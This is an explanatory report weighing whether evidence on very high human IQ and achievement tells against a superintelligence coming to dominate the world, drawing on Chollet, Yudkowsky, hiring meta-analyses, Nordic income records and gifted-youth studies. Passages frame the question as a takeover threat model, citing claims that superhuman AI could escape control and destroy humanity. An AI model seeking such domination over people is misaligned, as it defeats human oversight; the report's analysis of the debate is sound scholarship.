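# Human Intelligence, Achievement and Power, and Whether a Superintelligence Would Dominate

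## The argument from human intelligence and the terms it uses

The argument from human intelligence is an objection to the idea that a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best people at practically all mental work, would come to dominate the world. Sceptics observe that the cleverest humans do not rule everyone else, and that most of them never do anything remarkable. They argue that if a big advantage in intelligence brings people so little, there is no good reason to think a bigger one would give a machine control over everybody.

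The best-known version of the argument comes from François Chollet, the engineer who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. His essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) argues against the wider idea that an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI could build an improved version of itself, which would build another, and so on until AI far surpassed human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded, published a few days later.

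Chollet argued in the essay that if the brain were the deciding factor in what a person can do, people with extremely high IQs would live exceptional lives, solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and take over the world, but they do none of this. *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (Mind Matters, 2018) reprinted the passage with the numbers. Chollet granted that IQ correlates with success in life over most of the range, and that someone with an IQ of 130 is much more likely to do well than someone with an IQ of 70. But "this correlation breaks down after a certain point", and Chollet knew of no evidence that people at 170 have more impact in their fields than people at 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had 124, scores that plenty of mediocre scientists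 share.

Chollet argues that achievement depends instead on circumstances and civilisation. A clever person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. A modern scientist relies on computers, notation, colleagues and centuries of earlier results. Chollet compared the scientist's own share of the thinking to that of a single transistor on a chip. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet suggested that many people alive today are as gifted as Einstein but have never met the right problem at the right time.

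In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Flo Crivello draws the opposite conclusion from the same case. Many physicists in 1905 had university posts, more time and better company than Einstein, but he found special relativity while working as a clerk in a Swiss patent office. Neither argument settles much. Chollet's depends on unrecognised Einsteins whom nobody can count, and Crivello's shows only that good circumstances are not enough. Finding out how much each factor contributes requires measurements of large numbers of people.

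Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Among humans, intelligence beyond some level adds little achievement or power.
2. What holds within the human range holds beyond it.
3. So a superintelligence would not dominate.

Chollet argued that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today, because otherwise people of very high IQ would already show exceptional control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky objected mainly to this inference from people to machines, replying that all humans have nearly the same brain design, so the differences between them put no limit on what other designs could do. The same reasoning applied to the smartest chimpanzees would have ruled out the Moon landing. Someone could fully accept Chollet's claim about humans and still reject the conclusion about AI.

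An academic version of the argument appears in Kording and Marinescu's *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), which cites the finding that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful as one sign that the returns to intelligence level off. But the paper is about wages and output. Even if returns level off there, that would not by itself settle who wins a conflict, because a small advantage can decide a contest even where it adds almost nothing to total production.

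Sceptics also reach this conclusion through two arguments that don't depend on facts about IQ. The first uses the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that every search or learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a defined kind. Chollet took it to mean that general intelligence does not exist. The second is that the world limits what intelligence can achieve, because experiments are slow, data are scarce and some events are too chaotic for anyone to predict. Chollet has moved some way towards this view. In a March 2026 post quoted in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where at some point there is hardly any improvement left to make.

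### What the other side claims

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the starkest version of the opposing view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their thesis depends on several separate claims. The relevant one here is the capability claim that a superintelligent AI "would be capable of destroying humanity if it wanted to", as worded in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. Human IQ has no bearing on whether it would want to. An article in Lawfare lists the capability claim among the questions that the book leaves open.

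Here, "dominate" means to gain lasting control over what happens, despite opposition from everyone else. It means much more than being rich, famous or useful.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much capability they require. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which calls for a ban on developing it, uses the term for AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher standard in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Their definition requires a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. Such a system might consist of millions of copies running at once. They add that it would be neither all-knowing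 nor all-powerful, because physics and the theory of computation limit any reasoner.

The choice of definition affects how well evidence about humans applies to machines. A system slightly better than the best human at everything would be just outside the range that IQ studies cover, but one that outperforms a whole research field would be far outside it, and even the most gifted person would not show what it could do. This report uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive work, which falls between the two.

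### IQ and the general factor

Cognitive ability here means what intelligence tests measure, which is how well someone solves reasoning, verbal, numerical and spatial problems compared with other people. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, at 15 points. Scores roughly follow the normal curve, so about 2.3% of people score above 130 (+2 SD) and 0.135%, or one in 740, score above 145 (+3 SD). An IQ of 170 is +4.67 SD. The normal curve puts about 12,000 living people above 170, compared with the 50,000 in Chollet's essay. Scores this high are rough at best because there are so few people to calibrate the tests against.

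An IQ is a position among people, so "an AI with an IQ of 10,000" has no clear meaning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence cannot be reduced to any single linear quantity without being arbitrary, because AI systems mix superhuman insight with errors few humans would make. If that is right, nobody can test the inference from humans to machines by extrapolating the IQ scale.

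A single number summarizes a person's mental ability better than one might expect. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern that Garett Jones, in *Hive Mind*, calls the da Vinci effect. Psychologists call the shared component the general factor, or g. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college admission test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. The same essay mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, which may seem low for the best chess player alive or high for someone selected only for chess.

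A correlation (r) is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two things move together. When r is 0.4, people who are 1 SD above the mean on one measure are, on average, 0.4 SD above the mean on the other, though individuals vary widely around that average.

Correlations shrink when researchers study only people from a narrow band of the scale, an effect known as range restriction. If ability and success correlate at 0.4 in the whole population, the correlation falls to about 0.15 among people with IQs above 130, even if each extra IQ point still adds as much success on average as it does lower down. It falls because people in this group differ less in ability, so other factors account for a larger share of the differences in their success. A weak correlation among professors or chief executives is therefore poor evidence that intelligence stops mattering at their level.

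### Achievement and power

The claim about humans combines achievement (discoveries, inventions and income) with power (control over other people), but each needs separate evidence. Chollet's examples are scientists, yet the conclusion is about taking over the world, and a physicist who changes physics may have no power over anyone. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, attributes power mainly to the authority and trust that make others cooperate.

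Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nerds do not run the world. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the website of their book, they explain that by intelligence they mean whatever separates humans from mice. They count charisma, since it is also something brains do. This is a fair reply to anyone who pictures a superintelligence as a shy mathematician. But if intelligence means everything in the brain that helps a person succeed, then the claim that intelligence brings success is close to true by definition, and no study of people could count against it. If intelligence means only test performance, data could refute the claim about humans, but the term would cover only part of what a superintelligence would have.

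### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps in judging Chollet's examples. If ability and success both follow the normal curve and correlate at r = 0.4, with no plateau anywhere, then a person's expected position on one measure, in SDs from the mean, is 0.4 times their position on the other. Actual positions scatter around that expectation with an SD of √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92.

Among 10,000 people chosen at random, the most successful will be about 3.85 SD above average in success. If the correlation between ability and success is 0.4, that person's expected ability is 0.4 × 3.85, or about 1.5 SD above average, which is an IQ of 123. The ablest of the 10,000 will have an IQ of about 158, but their expected success is also only about 1.5 SD above average. That is better than roughly 94% of people, but not enough to make someone famous.

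Now start from ability and ask who reaches +3 SD in success, a level that 0.135% of all people attain.

| IQ | Ability in SD | Chance of reaching +3 SD in success | Relative to people in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.4 times |
| 115 | +1 | 0.23% | 1.7 times |
| 130 | +2 | 0.8% | 6 times |
| 145 | +3 | 2.5% | 18 times |
| 170 | +4.67 | 11% | 80 times |

A person at +3 SD in ability is about 18 times as likely as people in general to reach the top level, but will still miss it 97 times out of 100. So ability can matter a great deal even when the top achievers are not the ablest people, because very able people are rare. Among the 10,000, about 1,360 people have IQs between 115 and 130, and only 13 or 14 have IQs above 145. Each person in the larger group is less likely to reach +3 SD in success, but that group still includes five or six of the 13 or 14 people who do, while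 the smaller group includes, on average, fewer than one.

Feynman's and Watson's scores, and the many very high scorers who never do anything notable, are thus about what one would expect if greater ability kept improving the chance of success all the way up. Neither observation is evidence for a plateau, though neither rules one out. The example assumes a correlation and a bell curve for success, but real incomes and scientific output are far more lopsided than that. If there were a plateau above 130, the last three rows of the table would all show the same chance.

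## Population records: test scores, job performance and pay

If extra ability stopped improving job performance or pay above some level, two large sets of records should show it. Psychologists have pooled hundreds of studies that compare employees' test scores with their performance at work, and researchers in the Nordic countries can link the test scores of whole generations of conscripts to their later incomes.

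### Job performance

In a typical hiring study, researchers test the cognitive ability of a firm's employees and correlate the scores with supervisors' ratings. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised the existing studies in 1998 and put the correlation between ability and job performance at 0.51, which made ability tests look like one of the best hiring tools. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lowered the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which pools 153 samples and 40,740 people from studies done this century, puts it at 0.22.

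The difference is large in practice. At a correlation of 0.51, we would expect an applicant whose ability is 2 SD above the applicant average to do the job better than about 85% of applicants. The figure falls to 73% at 0.31 and 67% at 0.22.

Much of the fall comes from statistical corrections. The raw correlation in studies from this century averages only 0.16, and researchers adjust such figures upwards for two reasons. One is that supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and the random error in their ratings lowers the raw correlation. Researchers correct for this by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is roughly the correlation between two supervisors' ratings. With a reliability of 0.60, the value that Sackett and colleagues used, 0.16 becomes 0.21.

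The dispute begins with the other reason, range restriction, which means that the people a firm hires may differ less in ability than its applicants did. If a firm hires the applicants who score in the top half on the test, their scores have 60% of the spread of all applicants' scores, and correcting for this raises the correlation by 67%.

But in about 80% of studies, researchers test people who already have the job and who got it some other way, such as through an interview. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues found between ability and any other common hiring method was about 0.5. Hiring by such a method shrinks the spread of ability by at most 10%, unless the firm rejects more than 90% of applicants. Earlier researchers had nevertheless applied the large correction to every study.

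Other specialists think the old figure was closer to the truth, or even too low. In 2006 Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued that earlier work underestimated the correlation by about 25% because it used the wrong formula for indirect selection. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argued that whatever employers really select on could plausibly correlate with ability at 0.9, that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not unusual, and that the method behind the new estimate understates how much selection narrows the range. The reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), accepts that researchers should correct a study when they know who applied, which they usually don't, but maintains that the settings Oh and colleagues describe are too rare to make up most of the evidence. Neither side can settle this without data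 on applicants that most of the original researchers never collected.

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, raised an objection that matters more here. Employers select for ability even when they use no test, because school qualifications and interviews partly reflect it, and people drift into jobs that suit their ability. The estimates above all compare people in a given job, or applicants for one, so they leave out whatever ability contributed to making one person a surgeon and another a hospital porter. That is the right comparison for an employer choosing among applicants, but 0.22 is probably too low as a measure of how much intelligence contributes to success in life.

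Kulikowski also pointed out that the 0.51 applied to jobs of medium complexity, whereas the 0.31 pools jobs of every kind. Older research found that ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs. If that still holds, it counts against the idea that ability stops mattering in demanding work.

The even lower figure for this century may partly reflect a change in what supervisors rate. Sackett and colleagues describe a suggestion that the old data came mostly from manufacturing jobs, where output is easy to count, while employers now also value teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on ability. They also distinguish typical performance from maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest. American military research in the 1980s came close to measuring maximum performance. Soldiers carried out tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer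 ticked off each step, and most people try hard when watched. Sackett and colleagues expect ability to correlate more strongly with maximum performance, because typical performance also depends on effort. If they are right, ratings of everyday work understate how much ability adds to what people can do.

The argument continued in 2025 with another defence of the tests, *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, by Kulikowski, Oh and four other researchers. But even if researchers agreed on a correlation, it would not reveal a plateau, since a single figure for the whole range could be the same whether the benefit of ability rises steadily or levels off near the top. To find a plateau, they would have to follow the relationship from the bottom of the scale to the top.

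### Pay in Sweden, Finland and Norway

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used Swedish records to study 59,387 men who had taken a compulsory army test at 18 or 19. They followed each man's wages for 11 years centred on the age of 40. According to the paper's description of the sample, quoted on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023), the men were drawn from 670,203 who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, and the army had tested an average of 94% of each year's men.

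Over most of the wage range, better-paid men had clearly higher scores, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of roughly 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, even though, according to Linköping University (2023), they earned twice as much as the next 2%. Ability also levelled off, though less strongly, as occupational prestige rose. Differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability.

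Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected this, because some theories hold that social background and early advantages matter more than ability for reaching the very top. The team also suggested, in a statement from the University of Amsterdam (2023), that luck plays a major part. Of all the population evidence, this study comes closest to Chollet's claim that the link between intelligence and success no longer holds beyond a certain point.

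In *Steeper at the Top* (*European Sociological Review*, 2025; abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024), Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö analysed more than 350,000 men in Finland and as many in Norway. They found that average ability rose fastest among the highest earners. Men in the top 1% of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

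In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an early draft using only the Finnish data, Terviö (2023) compared the two countries. The Finnish and Swedish curves were very similar below the top tenth of earners but separated above it. The share of men in the highest of the army's nine score bands kept rising in Finland, reaching 29% among the top 1% of earners, while in Sweden it was flat from the 90th percentile and fell steeply above the 97th.

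The studies do agree that top earners are not extraordinarily intelligent on average. In all three countries, the top 1% score about 1 SD above the middle. A steady relationship with no plateau would give much the same result. With the 0.4 correlation between ability and success used in the earlier worked example, the top 1% would average 1.07 SD above the mean in ability.

The same model helps in interpreting the steep Finnish curve:

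| Position in earnings | Average ability percentile if r = 0.4 throughout | Average ability percentile in Finland |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 65 | 68 |
| Top 1% | 78 | 80 |

The match is close, although the model does not reproduce the flat stretch Terviö found among the lowest-paid 40% of men. Part of the steepness comes from using percentiles, because on a normal curve the step from the 98th to the 99th percentile is about ten times as large in SDs as the step from the 50th to the 51st. Terviö reports that the curve also steepens with standardised measures, so some of the effect may be real. Still, the Finnish data are better evidence against a plateau than for accelerating returns.

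None of these records can test Chollet's comparison between people with IQs of 130 and 170. On a nine-point army scale, everyone above +1.75 SD, or an IQ of about 126, gets the same top score. The Finnish scores are fine enough to identify the top 1%, which starts at the equivalent of IQ 135. But only about one person in 660,000 would score above 170, so a sample of 350,000 men would include an average of about 0.5 men at that level.

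### Why the results differ

The Nordic countries have similar economies and gave similar tests, so the disagreement is puzzling. Terviö checked several explanations with the Finnish data.

| Possible explanation | Check in the Finnish data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The nine-point scale is too coarse | Used a nearly continuous score as well | Same shape |
| The men's ages differ | Measured earnings at 35–40 instead of 35–45 | Little difference |
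| The Finnish figures count business income as earnings | Left it out | Little difference |
| Some men have incomplete records | Kept only the 336,000 with a test score and all 11 years of earnings | Little difference |
| Finnish statisticians cap the highest wages | Not removed, but a cap would tend to flatten the curve | Unlikely to explain the gap |
| Top earners take some of their pay as capital income | None | Open |
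| Some future top earners in Sweden made little effort on the test | None | Open |
| The Swedish test has four parts and the Finnish test three | None | Open |

The Persistent Ruminator blog post *IQ & Income* suggested that age might explain the disagreement after all. Its author thought the Swedish graphs for men 2, 10 and 20 years into their careers showed average ability still rising with pay at 20 years, though more slowly near the top. High ability might take a long time to raise pay. This is worth testing, but it can't easily explain the main disagreement, because Keuschnigg and colleagues' main panel covers about the same ages as the Finnish one.

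Chance is also a poor explanation for the plateau. The top 1% of the Swedish sample is only about 590 men, but that is enough to estimate their average ability to within roughly 0.1 SD. Sampling error could explain the slight dip at the very top, but not why ability fails to rise across the whole top tenth.

The Swedish researchers' sample selection looks like a better explanation. They kept fewer than one in ten of the men who entered work in the period, whereas Terviö used most of the native-born men in each birth year. The Swedish rules could have produced a plateau if they tended to exclude able men with very high earnings, such as those who moved abroad or left employment to run a company. Terviö's checks do not cover this possibility. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) posted a replication package for the later study, *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*, which should make it easier to run the same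 analysis on Swedish registers.

Another possibility is that top pay works differently in Sweden, though Terviö could not think of a mechanism for this. With Norway added, two of the three countries show no plateau. That makes a general law of diminishing returns less likely, but it doesn't show that the Swedish result is wrong.

### Two different questions

Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't directly test Chollet's claim, which is about how much people with a given level of ability go on to achieve. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of men with a given income, and the two relationships can be quite different.

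In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 100 are very able. Of these, 30 get well-paid jobs, as do 90 of the other 900. A lottery then gives one in ten of the 120 well-paid men an enormous salary. Very able men make up a quarter of the well-paid group and, on average, a quarter of those with enormous salaries, so a plot of ability against income would be flat at the top. Yet a very able man has a 3% chance of an enormous salary, compared with 1% for any other man.

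In this example ability helps people get into the well-paid group but has no influence on who does best within it. If ability also helped people move from a high salary to an enormous one, the average ability of the highest earners should keep rising with pay instead of levelling off. Persistent Ruminator similarly argues that a big benefit from IQs above 115 should pull the average IQ of high earners above 115. So the Swedish result, if it holds up, is evidence that ability has little to do with which well-paid men become the best paid, but a man with an IQ of 130 could still have a better chance of reaching the top than a man with an IQ of 115.

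Terviö also grouped the Finnish men by ability and compared their later earnings, which tests Chollet's claim directly. Average earnings rose throughout the ability range. The increase was almost linear between the 15th and 90th percentiles and slightly steeper above that, and the steepening was greater when he measured earnings in euros. Between the ages of 35 and 45, men in the top 1% for ability spent 11% of their recorded working years among the top 1% of all Finnish wage earners. Mid-career men would have a better than 1% chance of being in that group regardless of ability, since it is drawn from women and men of all working ages. But the 11% figure is still hard to reconcile with the idea that ability stops increasing earnings well below the top 1%.

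### Wealth, finance and inventions

Wages leave out much of what the richest people receive. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, studied Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975, including almost 1.2 million with labour earnings and almost 1 million with income from capital, meaning interest, dividends and profits from selling assets. They report that an extra SD of ability goes with about 20% more labour earnings and 60% more capital income. (An exact conversion of their second coefficient, 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, gives 75%.)

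Able men save more, but controlling for past savings reduced the association between ability and capital income by only a fifth. Able men also earned higher returns on their assets. Listed shares returned about 15% a year on average in the period studied, and each standard deviation of ability was associated with an extra 0.8 percentage points.

This gives some support to Terviö's suspicion that wage data miss part of the rewards that able people receive at the top. The support is indirect, because the average covers all men rather than just the highest earners. Ability is also a weak predictor of any one man's income. In Bastani and colleagues' analysis, ability and year of birth together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the logarithm of either kind of income.

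Evidence from finance, however, shows that top pay can rise a great deal without any rise in ability. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) found that average pay in Swedish finance rose from 110% of the private-sector average in the mid-1980s to 170% in 2014. The best-paid 1% in finance earned about 1.5 times as much as the best-paid 1% elsewhere in 1990 and more than 2.5 times as much in 2014. From 1990 to 2014, the army test scores of people working in finance did not improve, either on average or at the top.

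Pay rose in almost all of the 30 most common jobs in finance, including secretaries and doorkeepers. Workers in law, consulting, accounting and IT scored higher than those in finance but earned less. Böhm and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that finance firms made unusually large profits and shared them with their staff, though they can't rule out some skill that the tests miss. If industry can affect pay this much, large differences in pay among top earners need not reflect differences in ability. That would fit a plateau like the Swedish one.

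Chollet's examples were scientists, so inventions are closer than pay to what he had in mind. Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen linked Finnish army test scores to patent filings, and Terviö summarises their results. About 7% of men with the highest score on the visuospatial part of the test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. The share kept rising up to the highest cognitive scores. But about 93% of the top scorers never filed a patent, so someone who knew a few of them could easily conclude that their ability had made no difference. A patent is a modest achievement compared with Feynman's or Watson's work, and the figures don't show whose inventions mattered most.

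### What the records show about cause

The army tested these men years before their success was measured, so high pay can't have caused high scores. But other things could have caused both. Wealthy parents, for example, might help a son do well on the test and later help him find a good job or buy shares.

Comparing brothers removes much of this, because they usually share parents and a home. When Bastani and colleagues did so, the coefficient on ability fell by about 22% for labour earnings and 42% for capital income. Family background therefore seems to explain part of the link, especially for capital income, but more than half remains. However, the comparison also removes some real differences in ability between families, because brothers share about half of the genes that vary between people. It does not remove differences between brothers in health, friends or personality, which could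 affect both scores and income.

Adjusting for education and occupation has a far bigger effect, cutting the coefficient for labour earnings from 0.18 to 0.03. But ability helps people get into university and well-paid occupations, so this adjustment removes part of ability's effect on earnings. The true effect probably lies between the two figures.

The records also measure people against one another. If every man in Finland gained 15 IQ points, 1% of them would still be in the top 1% of earners. Ability benefits a person partly by putting them ahead of others, and that benefit depends on how able the others are. Income records alone can't separate it from the benefit of being able to do things that nobody could do before.

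## Very able children followed into adulthood

We can learn little from the army records about people with IQs well above 130, but psychologists have studied such people by testing large numbers of children, picking out the highest scorers and counting what they achieve over the following decades. Because the children are tested before they achieve these things, the results bear directly on Chollet's claim.

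### Terman's study and the laureates he missed

Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist who did much to bring IQ testing to America, began the first large study of this kind in California in 1921. He looked for children with IQs of at least 135 or 140, roughly the top 1%, and enrolled 1,528.

Two of the boys Terman turned down later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. William Shockley shared the 1956 prize for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won in 1968 for his work on elementary particles. None of the 1,528 children in Terman's study won a Nobel Prize. Nautilus treats this as an embarrassment for Terman, and critics have used it since the early 1990s as evidence against IQ tests.

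Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated Terman's selection to see how surprising the result was. They assumed 168,000 candidates and allowed for random error in the scores and for the link between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. Terman was unlikely to pick a future laureate in the simulations, mostly because laureates are rare and his cut-off was high. They also concluded that he could not practically have changed his methods enough to identify either man.

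The earlier worked example gives a similar result. Two of the 168,000 children became laureates, or one in 84,000. If ability and success correlate at 0.4 with no plateau, people with that rare a level of success have an average IQ of about 127, and only about 27% of them are above 135. A cut-off at 135 would then exclude both future laureates slightly more than half the time, so Terman's failure to select them is not evidence that ability stops mattering above some level.

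Terman's use of an overall score may also have counted against Alvarez, because such a score can hide the mathematical ability that a future physicist needs most. According to Splice Today's *A Difficult Genius*, he did well in maths but not on the verbal questions, and ended up with an IQ of 121.

Terman's subjects also show that a high IQ score does not guarantee success. Of the 150 least successful men in the group, only 8 earned a graduate degree, and dozens never went beyond high school, according to The Concord Review (2021). About 150 of the most successful men earned 98 graduate degrees in total.

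### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

A test written for 12-year-olds can't distinguish between children within the top 1%, because nearly all of them answer nearly everything correctly. Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He got round this problem by giving the SAT, which Americans normally take at 17 or 18, to 12-year-olds who had scored in the top few per cent on ordinary school tests. Their SAT scores were spread out much like those of students five years older. In the early 1980s, a maths score of 500 out of 800 before the age of 13 put a child in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000.

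In *Top 1 in 10,000*, Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) followed 320 children who had reached the 1-in-10,000 level in either mathematical or verbal reasoning, so a child like Alvarez, strong in only one of the two, could qualify. On the normal curve this level corresponds to an IQ of about 156. The researchers estimated the group's average IQ at 186, but that can't be a position on the normal curve, where only about one person in 26 million scores so high. At that rate, finding 160 such children, half the group, would mean testing more than four billion.

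By the age of 23, members of the group were pursuing doctorates at over 50 times the usual rate. That figure counts the 56% who had a doctorate or intended to get one, though only 12% had finished. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reports what the same 320 people had done by about the age of 38. Duke University's Talent Identification Program had meanwhile found another 259 children at the same level, and *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) compares the two groups.

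| Achievement | Stanley's group (320) | Duke group (259) | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% | About 2% |
| Patent | 15% | 9% | About 1% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% | Far below 2% |

The Duke group did somewhat worse on these measures, but 39% of them had published in a peer-reviewed journal, compared with 24% of Stanley's group. Both groups were far above the national rates, so the original result was not a fluke.

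*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) made a more demanding comparison, between 380 people from the 1-in-10,000 group and 586 people recruited as students at top American graduate programmes in maths, engineering and the physical sciences. The graduate students had already got through university and competitive admissions, and had chosen careers in which patents are common. By their mid-thirties, 27% of the graduate students had patents, compared with 15% of those picked out as children. But the two groups were about equally likely to have a tenured or tenure-track post at a top-50 university, and nearly everyone earning more than $250,000 a year came from the group picked out as children. People identified by a single SAT score at 12 had done about as well as students from some of the world's best graduate schools.

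The type of ability also mattered. Researchers gave 563 children in the top 1% a spatial test as well as the SAT. By the age of 48, 160 of them had published academic work or obtained a patent. Lubinski and Benbow report that SAT maths and verbal scores together explained 10.5% of the variation in which of four fields these 160 had contributed to, and that adding the spatial score raised this to 18%. According to *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, people's level of ability generally predicts how much they achieve, while their mix of strengths predicts the field in which they achieve it.

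### Testing for a threshold

None of this rules out a plateau. If everyone above an IQ of 130 had the same prospects, a group at 156 would still do far better than the general population. The idea that a higher IQ stops helping above some level is called the threshold hypothesis, and it is older than Chollet's essay. Stewart-Williams says in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* that people most often place the threshold at 120. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing very able people with even abler people.

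Doctorates give a rough first comparison of the top 1% with the top 1 in 10,000. Stanley's team identified 1,975 people in the top 1% in the 1970s, and 28% of the men and 24% of the women earned one. For the 1-in-10,000 group, Lubinski and colleagues reported in 2006 that 52% of the men and 54% of the women had done so. Kell and colleagues later found 44%, which is still well above the rate for the top 1%.

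The most direct test divides the top 1% into quarters. In an analysis described by Lubinski and Benbow, researchers ranked more than 2,300 participants in the top 1% by their combined SAT scores at age 13 and followed them for over 25 years. RIOT IQ's *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial Than Moderately High Intelligence*, a test vendor's article, compares the results for the top and bottom quarters. The last column of the table shows the worked example's predictions for a random sample of the top 1%, assuming a correlation of 0.4 and no plateau.

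| Outcome | Odds ratio observed | Odds ratio predicted with no plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 3.56 | 1.8 |
| Patent | 3.01 | 1.9 |
| Income in the top 5% | 2.31 | 1.7 |
| Scientific or literary publication | 4.55 to 4.97 | 1.9 |

An odds ratio compares two groups' odds of success, meaning the number who succeed divided by the number who don't. RIOT IQ presents these figures as how many times more likely the top quarter was to succeed, which overstates the gap when success is common. For example, if 20% of the bottom quarter earned doctorates, an odds ratio of 3.56 would mean that 47% of the top quarter did, a little over twice as many.

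These ratios are all larger than the no-plateau model predicts, and they should be close to 1 if ability stopped mattering anywhere below the top 1%. They may be larger than predicted because ability correlates with these achievements at more than 0.4. But Stanley's team also searched for extreme scorers, so its top quarter was probably abler than the top quarter of a random sample of the top 1%, which would also raise the ratios.

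*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compares people with the same level of qualification, to test whether abler children achieve more as adults only because they go further in education. Among 1,586 people in the top 1%, the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with their childhood maths score, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Lubinski and Benbow add that the pattern remains after accounting for the quality of the university people attended.

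Lubinski and Benbow think earlier researchers saw a threshold because of how they designed their studies. To detect differences within the top 1%, a study needs a test hard enough to separate people in that group, a large sample, achievements rare enough that most of them don't reach them, and enough years for people to build careers. The nine-point army scale in the Swedish wage study can't separate people within the top 1%.

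This is strong evidence against a plateau at an IQ of 120 or 130, at least for degrees, patents, publications and high incomes. The evidence is weaker at 170, the higher figure in Chollet's comparison, because even the 1-in-10,000 group starts at 156 and many of its members had scored close to the SAT's maximum in maths. Lubinski and Benbow also co-wrote most of these papers, so evidence from other researchers and a different test is especially useful.

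### The olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which each country enters up to six school students, who work on six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked up the later doctorates, publications and prizes in mathematics of all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000.

Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A contestant who scored one standard deviation (11 points) higher than another would typically have about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones. Although all the contestants were among their countries' best young mathematicians, differences in their scores still predicted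 their achievements decades later.

The gap was widest for the rarest achievements. Agarwal and Gaule compared gold medallists who had earned a doctorate in mathematics with everyone who had earned one at a top-ten university. The medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Only 0.2% of contestants, or about nine people, had won a Fields Medal, so this ratio is based on small numbers. In 2026, two of the four Fields Medals went to former gold medallists, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026). Tsimerman had a perfect score in 2004. However, the Fields Medal is only for mathematicians under 40, which favours people who develop early, as olympiad contestants do.

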